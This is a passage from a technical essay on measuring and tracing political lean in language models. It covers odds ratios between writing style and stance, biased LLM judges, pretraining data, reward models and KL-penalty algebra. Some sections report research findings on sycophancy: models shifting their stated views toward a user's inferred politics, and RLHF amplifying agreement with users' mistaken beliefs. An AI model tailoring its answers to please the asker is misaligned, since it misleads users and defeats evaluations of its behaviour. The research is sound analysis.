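Kamal and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt the test, since people don't change their politics after reading formulas. The educated-writer conjecture offers another explanation, because it predicts that training on neutral text will move a model's stances. After training on film reviews, 65% of the answers that Llama changed moved left, while after training on ordinary chat examples, 72% moved right. Style could have caused the difference, but so could an unreliable questionnaire. The experiment can't separate the two because it sorted datasets by political content, not style.

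Questionnaires may also fail to predict what models do elsewhere. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reviews recent audits, including one by Barmettler in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums.

Open-ended questions are closer to ordinary use, but a model may decline to take a position, and may do so more often for some users. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed their politics through small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT took a position and matched it to the user's, while Google's Gemma refused to take one with anyone. Anthropic's Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time but almost never answered anyone else. A later version of Grok stopped accommodating liberal users on abortion but still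 accommodated conservatives, so a measurement of one release may not hold for the next.

Timoneda varied the views users stated rather than their writing style, but the problem with refusals applies to style too. If a model answers formal requests freely but refuses most informal ones, a test that discards refusals may yield an odds ratio of 1 among the remaining answers. The developer should also report how often the model takes no position in each style.

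AI companies have mostly used sets of prompts that differ in political slant. According to Timoneda, OpenAI's 2025 evaluation uses about 500 prompts with five different slants and grades the answers for bias, while Anthropic's uses pairs of prompts that request opposing positions. For example, one prompt might request an essay in favor of a carbon tax and the other one against it. An even-handed model would help equally well with both.

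An essay written on request does not show what the model would say unprompted. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) argues that requests for writing help mostly measure whether a model follows instructions. This matters less for paired prompts, because their purpose is to compare how well the model helps each side. But a slanted prompt usually differs from a neutral one in both tone and content, so these evaluations don't isolate the effect of style. The developer could isolate it by writing each side's request both formally and informally. This would reveal a model that is balanced overall but favors one side when requests are formal and the other when they are informal.

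### Sampling error

Suppose a developer collects 400 answers in each style and sorts them by stance:

| Style | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | 280 | 120 |
| Informal | 180 | 220 |

These are the same shares as in the earlier example, so the odds ratio is again (280/120) / (180/220) = 2.85. Another 800 answers would give a slightly different number, so the developer needs a margin of error. The usual method works with the logarithm of the odds ratio, which is 1.048, because its sampling errors are more symmetric. Its standard error is

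√(1/280 + 1/120 + 1/180 + 1/220) = √0.0220 = 0.148.

The 95% interval for the logarithm of the odds ratio is 1.048 ± 1.96 × 0.148, or 0.757 to 1.339. Taking the exponential of both ends gives an odds ratio between about 2.1 and 3.8. The link is very unlikely to be a sampling accident, but its size is uncertain.

Suppose the left-leaning counts after training are 250 formal and 200 informal. The odds ratio is then 1.67, with an interval of 1.26 to 2.21. To test whether the link has weakened, the developer subtracts the logarithm of the new odds ratio from that of the old one, 1.048 − 0.511 = 0.537. The squared standard errors add, which gives a standard error of 0.207 for the difference. The old odds ratio is therefore 1.7 times the new one, with an interval of 1.1 to 2.6. Training probably weakened the link, but some of it remains.

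Showing that a link is gone takes more data. If 200 of the 400 answers in each style lean left, the odds ratio is 1, but the interval runs from 0.76 to 1.32. Narrowing it to between about 0.91 and 1.10 takes roughly 3,400 answers per style. The developer should also decide in advance how large a remaining link is acceptable. Priest tested whether the gaps in complaint decisions were below certain limits, but chose the limits after seeing the main results and so treats them only as rough benchmarks.

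These formulas assume that the answers are independent. Ten answers to one question give the developer less information about other questions than one answer to each of ten questions. A common solution is to repeatedly draw questions at random with replacement, keeping all the answers to each, and recalculate the odds ratio each time. Priest resampled whole complaints in this way.

The odds ratio also doesn't measure how often the model's stance changes between styles. If the table comes from 400 questions, each asked once in both styles, the stance must have changed on at least 100 of them. But the odds ratio would be the same with 140 changes, if the stance moved left in the formal version on 120 questions and right on 20.

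### When the judge reads style as politics

Developers often use a second language model to label open-ended answers as left- or right-leaning. This second model may itself treat formal prose as a sign of liberal views, given how well GPT-4o guessed people's party in the test by Lee and colleagues. Collecting more answers reduces sampling error but doesn't correct systematic mistakes like this.

Suppose a model has no link between style and ideology, and 200 of its 400 answers in each style lean left. If the judge mislabels 40 right-leaning formal answers as left-leaning and 40 left-leaning informal answers as right-leaning, it counts 240 formal answers and 160 informal answers as left-leaning. The odds ratio is then 2.25 instead of 1, so the judge's errors create a false link even though it labels 90% of the answers correctly, which would seem good in a comparison with human labels.

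A judge with the opposite habit could hide a real link. With the original counts of 280 and 180, mislabeling 50 left-leaning formal answers and 50 right-leaning informal ones would be enough to make both counts 230 and the odds ratio 1. Mistakes unrelated to style would also weaken the measured link. If the judge got a random 10% of labels wrong, the odds ratio would fall from 2.85 to about 2.3.

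There is some direct evidence that models misread style in this way, but it concerns age, not politics. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that several of six leading models treated a text's formality as a clue to who wrote it. As a result, three of them did no better than chance at the task.

Timoneda used two judges from different developers and checked them against human labels. But two judges trained on similar text may share a bias, and people also use word choice to guess a speaker's party. A more direct check is to write the same position in both styles and see whether the judge gives both versions the same label.

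The developer could also rewrite every answer in one plain style before the judge sees it. Priest tried this with complaints. For GPT-4o-mini, the rewriting removed 94% of the gap between education levels and 87% of the gap between social classes. For another system, it reversed two of the gaps, so the developer would have to test the rewriting with the judge they plan to use.

If people have labeled a sample of answers reliably in each style, the developer can correct the judge's counts. Let *h* be the share of truly left-leaning answers that the judge labels left, and *f* the share of right-leaning answers that it wrongly labels left. Then

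true left-leaning share = (judged share − f) / (h − f).

In the example with no real link, the judge labels 60% of formal answers left-leaning, with *h* = 1 and *f* = 0.2, so the true share is 0.4/0.8 = 50%. It labels 40% of informal answers left-leaning, with *h* = 0.8 and *f* = 0, which also gives 50%, so the corrected odds ratio is 1. The developer has to estimate *h* and *f* separately for each style, and a small human-labeled sample makes the final interval wider.

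## Finding which stage of training a political lean comes from

The left lean of many chat models has at least four possible sources. More than one may contribute, and each needs a different remedy.

| Possible source | Where the lean should appear | What a developer could change |
|---|---|---|
| Political views in the pretraining text | In the base model, whatever style it writes in | The pretraining text, or the views themselves through further training |
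| A link between the assistant's style and left-leaning authors | In the base model when it writes in that style, and in the chat model by default | The link |
| The people who rate answers | In the reward model, then in the chat model | The raters or their instructions |
| Company policy | In the chat model, on subjects the policy covers | The policy |

### Comparing base models with chat models

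One way to narrow the list is to put the same political questions to a base model and to the chat model built from it. Rozado gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 chat models and five base models in the winter of 2023–24. On the Political Compass Test, whose scales run from −10 to 10, the chat models averaged −3.7 on the economic scale and −4.2 on the social one, both left of center. The base models mostly scored close to the center, so the lean would seem to come from fine-tuning.

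However, the base models' scores were also hard to tell apart from scores produced by picking answers at random. About 42% of the base models' responses were unusable, compared with 11% for the chat models. Rozado used another language model to match the responses to the questionnaires' options. Its matches agreed with his own 93% of the time for chat models but only 56% of the time for base models. Random answers average out near the center on these tests, so they hide a real lean. If a base model with a true score of −3 answered coherently a third of the time and randomly otherwise, it would score about −1. Rozado considered the base model results suggestive but inconclusive.

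*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) added three methods that don't require a model to choose from a list. Rozado had models write policy recommendations and comments on public figures. He then checked whether the text used phrases more typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, whether the recommendations leaned left, and which side's politicians and journalists the models described more warmly. By all three measures, base models leaned slightly left and chat models generally leaned further left. On questionnaires, the base models again scored near the center.

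Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, cite earlier work in which base models leaned right and moved left after fine-tuning. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, also found that fine-tuning generally increases a liberal lean. They attribute the lean to liberal training text, human feedback, safety training and the dominance of liberal ideas in academic ethics.

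A model can move left during fine-tuning without learning any political views from it. In the earlier example, a base model takes the left-leaning side in 70% of its formal answers and 45% of its informal ones, or 57.5% overall. If fine-tuning changes only the style, so that the model always writes formally, the overall share rises to 70%. A developer who compared the two models might blame the raters or the company, even though the model learned the link between formal writing and left-leaning answers in pretraining.

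The developer could check by getting the base model to write like the assistant, for example with few-shot prompting, which means putting a few examples in the model's input without changing its weights. The prompt could contain polite, organized answers to questions about cooking or travel, followed by a political question. If the base model then leaned as far left as the chat model, that would point to the style link, while staying near the center would suggest that fine-tuning added something else. Rozado's questionnaires don't provide this comparison, because he wrapped the questions in neutral instructions meant only to get a usable answer.

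### When fine-tuning adds a lean of its own

Some leans seem to come from fine-tuning. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) tested seven base models and the chat models made from them on short accounts of conflicts between two countries. In one, a country shoots down another's military aircraft after it crosses the border. The models had to choose which country had acted more justifiably or, in other versions, less justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles and the order of their names, so that always choosing the defender or the first country named would not look like a preference for a particular nation.

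Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. After fine-tuning, the models from all three Western developers became less favorable to China, while those from three of the four Chinese developers became more favorable. The largest change was in Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The base version's odds of siding with China were about 0.86 to 1, and the chat version's were about 18 to 1.

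A shared assistant style can't easily explain why models from different countries moved in opposite directions. But the pattern across developers is weak evidence, since by chance alone at least six of seven models would move toward their maker's side about 6% of the time. Only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that base models may have preferences that a forced choice between two countries doesn't reveal. The experiment also doesn't show whether the shifts came from raters, example answers or a deliberate policy.

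The language of the prompt also affected the answers, much as style might. The chat model from the French company Mistral disfavored France in English but favored it in French. This result is shaky because in English the model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 9%.

Researchers can make a finer comparison when a developer releases a copy of the model after every stage. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) used the four released versions of Olmo 3 to trace biases in arbitrary choices. They asked each of 4,442 questions 30 times. The questions all had many acceptable answers, and one asked for a random popular butterfly. They then put each question into 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. After supervised fine-tuning, the model chose the monarch every time when asked directly and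 93% of the time in the everyday situations. When asked for a random number, it chose 42 in 73% of direct answers but only 13% of answers in the everyday situations.

Biases that persisted when the situation changed mostly came from pretraining. They affected 9.8% of questions in the base model and 12.6% in the final model, while biases that depended on the wording rose from 8.0% to 38.9% of questions. After supervised fine-tuning, the most persistent biases matched the base model's top answer 62% of the time, compared with 21% for the least persistent.

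A developer could adapt this method to politics by asking about rent control in a letter to a newspaper, a speech and a text to a friend. If the model took the same side everywhere, the developer would look first at pretraining as the source. If it took different sides, the developer could not safely conclude that the lean came from fine-tuning, because a link between style and stance learned in pretraining would also make the model's answers differ between the speech and the text message.

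### What the training text contains

If the lean comes from the training text, that text should lean left. Most developers keep their training data private, but Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the data behind three open models, Olmo, Falcon 2 and Pythia, for *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They used language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In the latest version of the study, which covers Olmo 3, about 5.4% of pretraining documents had a political lean. Every pretraining collection had 1.66 to 2.55 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones.

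The true imbalance may be larger, because the labeling models often misclassified left-leaning articles as neutral. Ceron and colleagues also checked which news outlets the documents came from. Among documents from outlets with a known leaning, 80% to 86% came from left-leaning ones. But 74 of the 94 outlets on their list (79%) were left-leaning, so this check is weaker evidence of an imbalance than it seems.

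An earlier version of the study, which used the data for Olmo 2, also compared the types of websites that political documents came from. It covered a main pretraining collection and a more carefully filtered one from late in pretraining. Counting only the 25 most common sources, the shares were:

| Collection | Type of source | Share of left-leaning documents | Share of right-leaning documents |
|---|---|---|---|
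| Main | Major news outlets | 11% | 7% |
| Main | Blogs | 12% | 17% |
| Filtered | Major news outlets | 14% | 1% |
| Filtered | Blogs | 7% | 21% |

The Guardian and HuffPost were the largest sources of left-leaning text. Almost all the right-leaning documents in the filtered collection were blog posts, and other sources included a creationist institute and the website Conservapedia.

From these shares, the odds ratio between news outlets and blogs is (11/7) / (12/17), or about 2.2, in the main collection. It is about 42 in the filtered collection, although the rounded figure of 1% makes this very imprecise. Most news articles go through an editor, unlike most blog posts, so a model trained on this text could come to associate polished prose with left-leaning positions, as the educated-writer conjecture assumes. Filtering for quality may strengthen the association. However, Ceron and colleagues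 did not measure the style of the documents, and some blogs are as carefully written as newspaper articles.

The fine-tuning data had less political content, at about 2.5% of documents, but a stronger lean. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.29 to 1 in the supervised fine-tuning examples and by 4.47 to 1 in the DPO pairs. Some of this text may come from examples that teach a model to refuse offensive requests, since one common topic in both sets included words such as "stereotypes", "harmful", "respect" and "inclusive". Fine-tuning could therefore teach Olmo left-leaning positions directly, independent of style.

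Ceron and colleagues also compared the stances in the training text with the models' own stances on eight policy issues, including migration, the environment and the welfare state. For Olmo 3, the correlation was 0.92 between the base model and its main pretraining collection, 0.96 between the supervised fine-tuned model and its fine-tuning data, and 0.93 between the DPO model and its DPO data. The correlation was 0.88 for Falcon 2. For Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, it was 0.66 and could have been due to chance. Because the correlation was already high for the Olmo 3 base model, the researchers suggest that the match between text and model comes from pretraining.

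However, the correlations can't really identify the stage, because the text from every stage leaned the same way on each issue and the pretraining collections' stances correlated with one another at an average of 0.96. A model's stances would therefore probably correlate strongly even with a collection it wasn't trained on. Each correlation is also based on only eight issues. Ceron and colleagues note that the correlations show association, not causation. Testing for causation would require training otherwise identical models on text with different political balances.

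### Would a merely helpful assistant be apolitical?

One online post reports that a model gave more authoritarian answers after being fine-tuned on text in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. The post suggests, much as the educated-writer conjecture does, that chat models might lean left for a similar reason.

A commenter disagreed that a model adopts the average politics of the people it writes like. If it did, they argued, a model trained only to be eager to help, direct and knowledgeable about coding would tend to stay out of politics and readily entertain whatever views a user proposed. The commenter blamed company policy for the lean, saying that most companies had trained their models never to be talked into anything too right-leaning, even views that are common among the public.

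They pictured the political statements a person is willing to make as a bell curve. The center is the person's usual position, and the width reflects how open they are to other views. An open-minded Democrat, for example, can be persuaded that some Republican policies have merit. On this account, company policy has both moved the center of the model's curve to the left and cut off its right-hand side.

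If the commenter's argument is right, training for helpfulness alone shouldn't move a model left, and chat models shouldn't move right for conservative users. The commenter offered no experiment, but both predictions can be tested.

An early experiment is relevant to the first prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *How Do AIs' Political Opinions Change As They Get Smarter And Better-Trained?* describes how Perez and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write many test statements, such as ones a liberal or a conservative would agree with. They gave the statements to models trained with different amounts of reinforcement learning from human feedback. This training apparently rewarded helpfulness and left out the usual training against harmful answers.

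With more of this training, the models agreed more often with both liberal and conservative statements. Agreement with liberal statements rose more, so the net shift was to the left. This counts against the idea that the lean comes only from training models to avoid scandal.

The same models moved toward Buddhism, which the raters and the company presumably were not trying to promote. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the models had learned to answer every question as a nice, helpful person would, and drew on stereotypes about such people's religion and politics. This explanation is close to the link between style and ideology, but being nice involves what a person says as well as how they say it. It is also only a theory about models from 2022. Perez and colleagues also considered whether the models said whatever they guessed the user wanted to hear, which would explain why agreement rose on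 both sides.

Newer models don't fit the second prediction well either. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all leaned left by default. But their answers moved to the right when the prompt presented the person asking as a conservative Republican. Across the six models, these shifts were eight times as large as shifts to the left.

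The models that leaned furthest left by default also moved furthest right. The researchers took this as a sign that the usual lean is partly a response to who seems to be asking, rather than a fixed disposition. A model may give left-leaning answers to a bare political questionnaire if it looks like the work of a left-leaning academic. But a model that starts on the left also has more room to move right, which could explain the result even if the model infers nothing about the asker. Either way, company policy has not locked these models into left-leaning answers. Policies may still matter for particular subjects, such as abortion, where Timoneda found large differences between companies' models.

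A policy could also have unintended political effects. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the usual training goals, such as harmlessness and honesty, rest on norms that correlate strongly with left-leaning principles. If so, a developer could not remove the lean completely without changing those goals. Meta, by contrast, has described the left lean of leading models as a bias problem.

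Rozado likewise warns that the lean doesn't prove companies inject their politics on purpose. It could come from companies' instructions to raters, or from cultural norms that a model extends to political questions. Some developers have trained their models on ChatGPT's answers, which could have spread its lean to other companies' products, but Rozado doubts that this could explain the results for every model he tested.

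### Reward models trained only on facts

Raters could pass on their own politics through the reward model. Fulay and colleagues tested three public reward models on 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. For example, one pair was about whether the law should require paid family leave or let employers decide. GPT-3.5 wrote the pairs, with instructions to keep the two statements similar in style and length. All three reward models gave higher average scores to the left-leaning statements.

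To remove the influence of raters' preferences, Fulay and colleagues then trained reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets, covering facts from Wikipedia, school science, questions that tend to elicit false answers, and simple facts such as the location of the British Museum. At most about 2% of any dataset was political, and they removed the political examples they found. They trained Pythia models of three sizes on each dataset. In 11 of the 12 combinations of size and dataset, left-leaning statements still received higher average scores, and the larger models usually leaned further left.

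No one had rated these training examples for tone or agreeableness, so raters' tastes can't explain this lean. Fulay and colleagues did not identify its source, and there are several competing explanations.

One possible explanation is that the facts favor the left on some issues. This fits the results on climate change, where the models preferred left-leaning statements. It fits less well on labor unions, where the models also leaned strongly left but many of the questions are about values. On taxes and the death penalty, the models preferred right-leaning statements. MIT News' *Study: Some language reward models exhibit political bias* raises the question of whether developers would have to give up some truthfulness to get an unbiased model. The experiment doesn't answer this question, because facts like the location of the British Museum don't settle policy questions like whether family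 leave should be mandatory.

Style is another possible cause of the lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more words like "not", a reward model could learn to give both lower scores. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a much simpler model that uses only three-word sequences. It showed a similar lean when trained on the simple facts, so style may explain the result for that dataset. On the other three datasets, its scores had no clear relationship to those of the larger models. The researchers concluded that style doesn't explain most of the lean.

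This test covers only patterns that a model can learn from the factual datasets, but the educated-writer conjecture involves knowledge from pretraining. A large model might recognize true statements as the kind a careful, educated author writes, and then give higher scores to other statements such an author would make. The three-word model had no pretraining, so it could not have learned who tends to write that way. Its failure to reproduce the lean is therefore weak evidence about the conjecture.

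Yoon Kim, an MIT computer scientist who was not involved in the work, told MIT News that a large language model stores many properties of text in an entangled form, so training it for one task can bring out unexpected biases. The test statements could also account for part of the lean. GPT-3.5 wrote both the left-leaning and right-leaning statements, and if it wrote the left-leaning ones more convincingly, a reward model might score them higher for that reason. Fulay and colleagues caution that text from language models can introduce biases of this kind.

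### Values that reward models inherit

Developers usually make a reward model by taking an existing language model and training it to produce a score instead of text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the original model's values survive this training. The study covers ten leading reward models, six trained from versions of Meta's Llama and four from versions of Google's Gemma.

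They asked a question with a one-word answer and had the reward model score every token in its vocabulary. In earlier work, some of the same researchers had asked for the greatest thing ever. The highest scores went to variations of "Love" in a reward model that began as Gemma and to variations of "Freedom" in one that began as Llama. The same developer had trained both models on the same human comparisons.

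To see whether this reflected a wider pattern, Christian and colleagues used psychologists' lists of "agency" words, which concern individual goals (such as "success" and "skills"), and "communion" words, which concern relationships (such as "friends" and "family"). They asked for the best or worst thing in 54 different ways. For the best thing, the Llama group ranked agency words higher than the Gemma group did, and the Gemma group ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma group, compared with about 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama group.

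The same differences were present before reward training. The researchers looked at the probabilities that Gemma and Llama gave to these words as ordinary language models. Both the chat and base versions showed the pattern, so it comes from pretraining.

They also looked for the biggest differences between the two chat models without choosing a list of words in advance. If *p* is the probability that Gemma gives to a token and *q* is the probability that Llama gives to it, the token's score is

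½(p + q) × (log q − log p).

The second factor is positive when Llama favors the token and negative when Gemma does. DPO turns a change in probabilities into a reward, and this factor can likewise serve as the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. The first factor keeps out tokens that neither model would use. In one comparison, "Freedom" scored highest of more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above the pair of asterisks that models use to start bold text. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap was generally wider for larger models.

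Finally, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical comparisons and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about the same. On another dataset, they varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000. More data made the final gap smaller, and it took about 100,000 comparisons to close it.

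Training on many comparisons did not always remove the differences between reward models built on different base models. Reward models that started from Alibaba's Qwen favored communion even more than the Gemma ones did, and they still differed from both other groups after 100,000 comparisons. In a pair of reward models from other developers, the gap between Llama and Gemma was still large after more than 630,000 comparisons. Those developers used a method that preserves the original model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its values too. Christian and colleagues did not test that explanation separately.

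These experiments measure values rather than style or political lean. A one-word answer leaves almost no room for style, and preferring freedom to love is not a left-wing or right-wing position. The bold text marker shows that Gemma and Llama also differ in layout, but the experiments don't connect that difference to the difference in values. They do show that reward models trained on the same comparisons from the same raters can still have different values.

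The lean that Fulay and colleagues found could also be inherited from the base models, since all their fact-trained reward models started from the same Pythia family. A developer could test this by taking several base models with different political leans and training a reward model from each on the same facts. If the reward models' leans varied with those of their base models, the lean would probably come from pretraining. If they all leaned left by the same amount, it would more likely come from the facts or the test statements. Writing every test statement in both a formal and an informal style would then show how much of the inherited lean depends on style.

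## What a reward must contain to break a link

When a model links formal prose with left-leaning positions, most fine-tuning rewards that discourage the lean change how often the model takes each side but leave the odds ratio unchanged. This follows from the formula for the best model under a KL penalty.

### The best model under a KL penalty

Under a KL penalty, the best model gives each answer its base probability times exp(reward/λ), rescaled:

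π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x).

To prove this, solve the formula for r(x, y) and substitute the result into the goal of training, the average reward minus the KL penalty. For any model π, the goal then equals

λ log Z(x) − λ × KL(π, π\*),

where KL(π, π\*), the KL divergence, is the average of log[π(y | x)/π\*(y | x)] over π's own answers. The first term is the same for every model. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when two models give identical probabilities, so π\* alone reaches the maximum.

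*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this formula as Bayesian updating. The base model is the prior, meaning the expectations before any evidence, and exp(r/λ) is the evidence. Rewarding formality is like telling a well-informed reader that a text is formal. If formal writers tend to lean left, the reader will expect more left-leaning positions but has no reason to revise the association between formality and politics.

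### Why style scores and stance scores leave the link in place

Suppose each of a model's possible answers has a style, formal (F) or informal (I), and a stance, left-leaning (L) or right-leaning (R). Let P₀(s, t) be the base model's probability of giving an answer with style *s* and stance *t*, and let P(s, t) be that probability after training.

Suppose the reward scores only style, with a(F) points for a formal answer and a(I) for an informal one. Then

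P(s, t) = P₀(s, t) × exp(a(s)/λ) / Z.

Left-leaning and right-leaning formal answers get the same factor, so each stance's share of formal answers doesn't change. The same is true of informal answers.

Now suppose the reward is a style score plus a stance score, a(s) + b(t). The exponential of a sum is a product, so

P(s, t) = P₀(s, t) × exp(a(s)/λ) × exp(b(t)/λ) / Z.

The odds ratio is

[P(F, L) × P(I, R)] / [P(F, R) × P(I, L)].

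The numerator of the odds ratio contains each style once and each stance once, and so does the denominator. All the new factors therefore cancel, leaving the base model's odds ratio. λ cancels too, so the strength of the KL penalty makes no difference.

Only a score for the combination, c(s, t), can change the odds ratio. It multiplies the ratio by

exp([c(F, L) − c(F, R) − c(I, L) + c(I, R)] / λ).

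To bring an odds ratio of 2.85 down to 1, the part in square brackets has to equal −λ × log 2.85, or about −1.05λ.

The algebra also applies to links between the user's style and the answer's stance. A stance score multiplies the odds of a left-leaning answer by the same factor whether the request is formal or informal, so the ratio of the two odds doesn't change.

Real rewards also depend on qualities such as accuracy and detail. The factor for each combination of style and stance is then the average of exp(r/λ) over the base model's answers with that combination. If the base model's formal left-leaning answers were unusually detailed, a reward for detail would strengthen the link without scoring style or stance.

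Broad categories can also mislead. Suppose half of the formal answers are very formal and 80% of those lean left, while the other half are mildly formal and 60% of those lean left, so 70% of formal answers lean left overall. A reward that made very formal answers three times as common as mildly formal ones would raise the overall share to 75%, even though the share at each level of formality stayed the same.

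### A worked example

Suppose the base model writes 30% of its answers formally and, as in the earlier examples, 70% of the formal answers and 45% of the informal ones lean left. A developer gives each formal answer a reward of about 3.8λ, which raises the share of formal answers to 95%. The reward does not depend on an answer's politics, but the share of all answers that lean left rises from 52.5% to 68.8%.

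Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general rule for such shifts in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but the rule applies to any trait. The share of answers with the trait changes by the covariance between the trait and exp(r/λ) among the base model's answers, divided by Z. In the example, 40% of the base model's left-leaning answers are formal, compared with 19% of its right-leaning ones. Left-leaning answers therefore earn a higher average score, and a developer auditing the reward would find that it favors the left, although it has no political term. The rule also implies that stances don't shift on questions where the base model always takes the same side.

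To restore balance, the developer could subtract about 0.79λ from the reward for every left-leaning answer. Half of all answers would then lean left, including 51% of formal answers but only 27% of informal ones. The odds ratio would still be 2.85. The model would pass a test of overall balance only because it writes so few informal answers.

Breaking the link requires a different correction for each style. Left-leaning formal answers need a penalty of 0.85λ, and left-leaning informal answers need a bonus of 0.20λ. The two corrections differ by 1.05λ, as the formula requires.

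| Reward | Formal answers | Formal answers leaning left | Informal answers leaning left | All answers leaning left | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 30% | 70% | 45% | 52.5% | 2.85 |
| Formality | 95% | 70% | 45% | 68.8% | 2.85 |
| Formality, flat penalty on left-leaning answers | 94% | 51% | 27% | 50% | 2.85 |
| Formality, separate correction for each style | 91% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 |

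(Raising the formality score to 4.4λ would bring the last model back to 95% formal answers.)

If a much larger flat penalty cut the odds of a left-leaning answer by a factor of 100, 2.3% of formal answers and 0.8% of informal ones would lean left. The gap would shrink from 25 percentage points to 1.5, but the odds ratio would still be 2.85, and the model would almost never take the left-leaning side.

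Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement as the smallest change that keeps sycophancy from rising above the base model's level. The equivalent for politics would be a penalty on left-leaning answers that kept their share at 52.5%. This is another flat penalty, so it would not weaken the link.

### Counting the corrections

Suppose a developer cares about 20 features of style, such as hedging and bullet points, and 30 political issues. Scoring each feature and each issue separately takes 50 scores. But each feature can have its own link to each issue, so breaking every link takes 20 × 30 = 600 corrections. If the features also matter in combination (hedging might signal one thing in formal prose and another in slang), there are 2²⁰ possible styles, or about a million. Correcting each style on all 30 issues would then take about 31 million corrections.

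A reward model can learn scores for combinations of style and ideology from human comparisons without anyone listing them. To break the link, though, the raters would have to object to left-leaning answers more when they were formal than when they were informal. The difference would also have to be the right size, which depends on λ and the base model's odds ratio, and raters know neither. The reward model may also have inherited a preference from the model it was initialized from.

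### Why an accurate reward model is not enough

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the KL penalty passes on the base model's bias even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. When the penalty's weight λ is 1, the trained model's odds of giving one answer over another are the base model's odds times the odds that a person prefers that answer. If people are evenly split and the base model favors the first answer 70% to 30%, the trained model does too. If 60% of people prefer the first answer, the trained model favors it 78% to 22%.

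Base models can start from much more lopsided odds than these. When Xiao and colleagues had Llama-2-7B write two answers to the same prompt, the model often gave one of them nearly all of the probability. The reward model's preferences between the same answers were more moderate. With odds that extreme, training may never get the model to give the less likely answer, even if many people prefer it.

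Stopping training early reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, since the target itself is biased. Replacing the KL divergence with another measure from the same mathematical family doesn't remove it either. Under any of these measures, answers with equal rewards get the same factor, so a reward for style alone still preserves the stance shares within each style. (For a style score plus a stance score, the exact cancellation depends on the exponential, so it is special to the KL penalty.)

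Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers. The base model's probabilities then drop out of the formula, and each answer's probability is proportional to exp(r), where r is its reward. Used alone, the bonus would give some probability to nonsense, so they keep the KL penalty for text that is very unlikely under the base model. With λ = 1, the divergence between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Llama's answers also became more than twice as long.

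The experiments did not cover political links, and the method might not remove them. The method counts every distinct answer separately, so if the acceptable formal answers included many more left-leaning texts than right-leaning ones, formal answers would still lean left.

### When training misses the optimum

The cancellation holds for the exact optimum, which a training run may not reach. Korbak and colleagues distinguish failing to reach the target from choosing the wrong one. A run that falls short could leave a link weaker or stronger than the formula predicts.

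The formula assumes that training can set the probability of each answer to each request independently. A real network uses the same weights for everything, so rewarding formality on cooking questions could change its stances on political ones. Shapira and colleagues note that PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, approximates the formula when it runs close to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists variations in the KL penalty's direction, normalization and method of estimation. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen KL distance.

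Very weak KL penalties cause a different problem by letting the model concentrate on a few answers. With no penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, even if the reward is perfect. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* finds that the optimum itself tends to concentrate on few answers when the penalty is weak. If nearly all of a model's answers are formal and left-leaning, the developer can't estimate its odds ratio reliably, because other combinations of style and ideology hardly ever occur.

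Some developers have a language model write several answers and keep the one a reward model scores highest, without training the language model further. Shapira and colleagues show that this also amplifies traits associated with high rewards. But because selection depends on how answers rank, not on exp(r/λ), a reward that adds a style score to a stance score can change the odds ratio. Suppose the base model writes two answers, and the reward always ranks formal above informal and, within a style, right-leaning above left-leaning. Keeping the higher-ranked answer raises the odds ratio from 2.85 to about 7.7, even though the stance score was meant to counter the left lean.

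### Comparing stances across versions of one question

Instead of setting hundreds of corrections by hand, a developer could use an objective that produces them. The developer writes each question in a formal and an informal version, samples answers to both, and has a scorer label each answer's stance. If p(F) and p(I) are the left-leaning shares for the two versions, the objective subtracts

μ × [p(F) − p(I)]²,

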